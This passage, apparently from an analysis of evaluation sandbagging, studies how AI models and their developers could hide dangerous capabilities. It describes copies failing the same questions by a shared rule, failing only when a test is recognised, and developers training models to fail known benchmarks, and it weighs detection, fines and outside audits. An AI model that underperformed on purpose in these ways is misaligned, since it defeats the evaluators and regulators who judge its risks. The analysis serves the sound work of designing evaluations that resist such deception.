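The copies don't need to communicate to reach a particular total. If each copy randomly chooses to answer correctly 40 per cent of the time, their combined score on 1,000 questions will almost always fall between 37 and 43 per cent. But repeated testing would expose this strategy. A model using it would get almost every question right at least once in ten attempts, while a weak model would keep failing the questions that were beyond it, as long as they were hard to guess.

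The copies have to fail the same questions to look weak under repeated testing. They could do this without communicating if they followed a shared rule, such as failing every question that involves a certain kind of vulnerability. Copies have the same weights, so a rule that training has built into one is present in all of them. Coordination is therefore easier when the copies share a fixed disposition than when each has to work out a strategy in its own reasoning.

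Different versions of a model are less likely to act alike. If a model started to hide a capability late in training, earlier versions might already have shown it, and the evaluator would see the score rise and then fall. Anthropic's samples of unfinished and helpful-only versions allow some comparison of this kind. A score can also fall for innocent reasons, such as safety training that removed knowledge, so a fall would be a reason for further tests.

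### The developer as a second player

The games so far assume that only the AI might want a low score. A developer can want one too, since a model that scores below the threshold for dangerous capabilities is cheaper to release. Volkswagen's test-detecting software is a precedent. The cars had no preferences, but their manufacturer wanted them to pass emissions tests without having to be as clean on the road. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust in normal driving, and American regulators made the case public in 2015.

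An AI developer could sandbag an evaluation without special software by leaving out effective prompting methods, stopping testing before fine-tuning the model, or training the model to fail one well-known benchmark. Outsiders would struggle to tell any of these from ordinary carelessness or a limited budget.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model a developer that responds strategically to a test. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, and the developer then decides what model to build. Neither side knows every task that matters to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer concentrates on those and has no incentive to improve on others. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private set, the developer's best strategy is to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. The better the developer's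 beliefs match what society needs, the less the evaluator loses.

Each published result reveals some of the private tasks. In one version of the model with 400 possible tasks, the bound on the evaluator's loss reaches about 9 per cent of its maximum after ten rounds if each round reveals four tasks, and about 44 per cent if each reveals 32. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can counter this by continually finding gaps in its tests and adding tasks to fill them. Their experiments use real benchmark data but simulate the developers, so they don't measure how companies behave.

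The developer in this model wants a high score, because a place on a leaderboard brings customers and investment. The result doesn't directly apply to a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, but keeping the tasks private could still make deception more damaging to the product. Suppose 400 useful programming tasks depend on the same skill as hacking, and a test publishes 20 of them. A developer could train its model to fail those 20 and lose only 5 per cent of the useful tasks. If the test tasks were private and could be any of the 400, the model would have to fail more than half of the 400 to keep its expected score below half, which would ruin the product.

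This raises k, the cost of hiding in the two-type game, but only if the model can't recognise the test. A developer that could make the model fail only when it detected an evaluation would lose nothing in real use, just as Volkswagen's customers lost nothing on the road.

Several earlier conclusions change if the developer has its own motive. Payments to the AI and threats against it become irrelevant if the AI isn't choosing the score. The penalty has to fall on the company, which makes deterrence easier in some ways because a company has assets, can sign contracts and clearly dislikes losing money. If open release were worth $100 million more to the company than restricted release, and the fine for deception were $900 million, a 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter a company that cared only about the average outcome.

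Searching transcripts for deceptive reasoning also becomes less useful, because a model trained to fail a benchmark can do so without deceptive reasoning, and its developer can honestly report that the transcripts contain none. Imitation is one-sided for developers too, since they can make a capable model look weak but can't make a weak model look capable, so high scores remain trustworthy. An outside evaluator may still recover the capability by fine-tuning the model if the developer gives it access to the weights.

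A developer that evaluates its own models may also tolerate more risk than the public. The threshold of 10 per cent assumes that the evaluator bears the whole harm of 9. If the company bears a third of it, its threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, it would release a model that should be restricted once the harm to others is counted.

A developer's own interest in a low score affects how hard it looks for sandbagging by the AI. In the earlier calculations, the detection rate d was a property of the test, but someone has to pay for that test. When a low score suits both the AI and the developer, neither gains much from a second, more thorough evaluation, even without an agreement between them. An outside evaluator with no stake in the release would have more reason to run one. It would also need to test the version customers use, since a developer could submit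 a weaker model than the one it sells.
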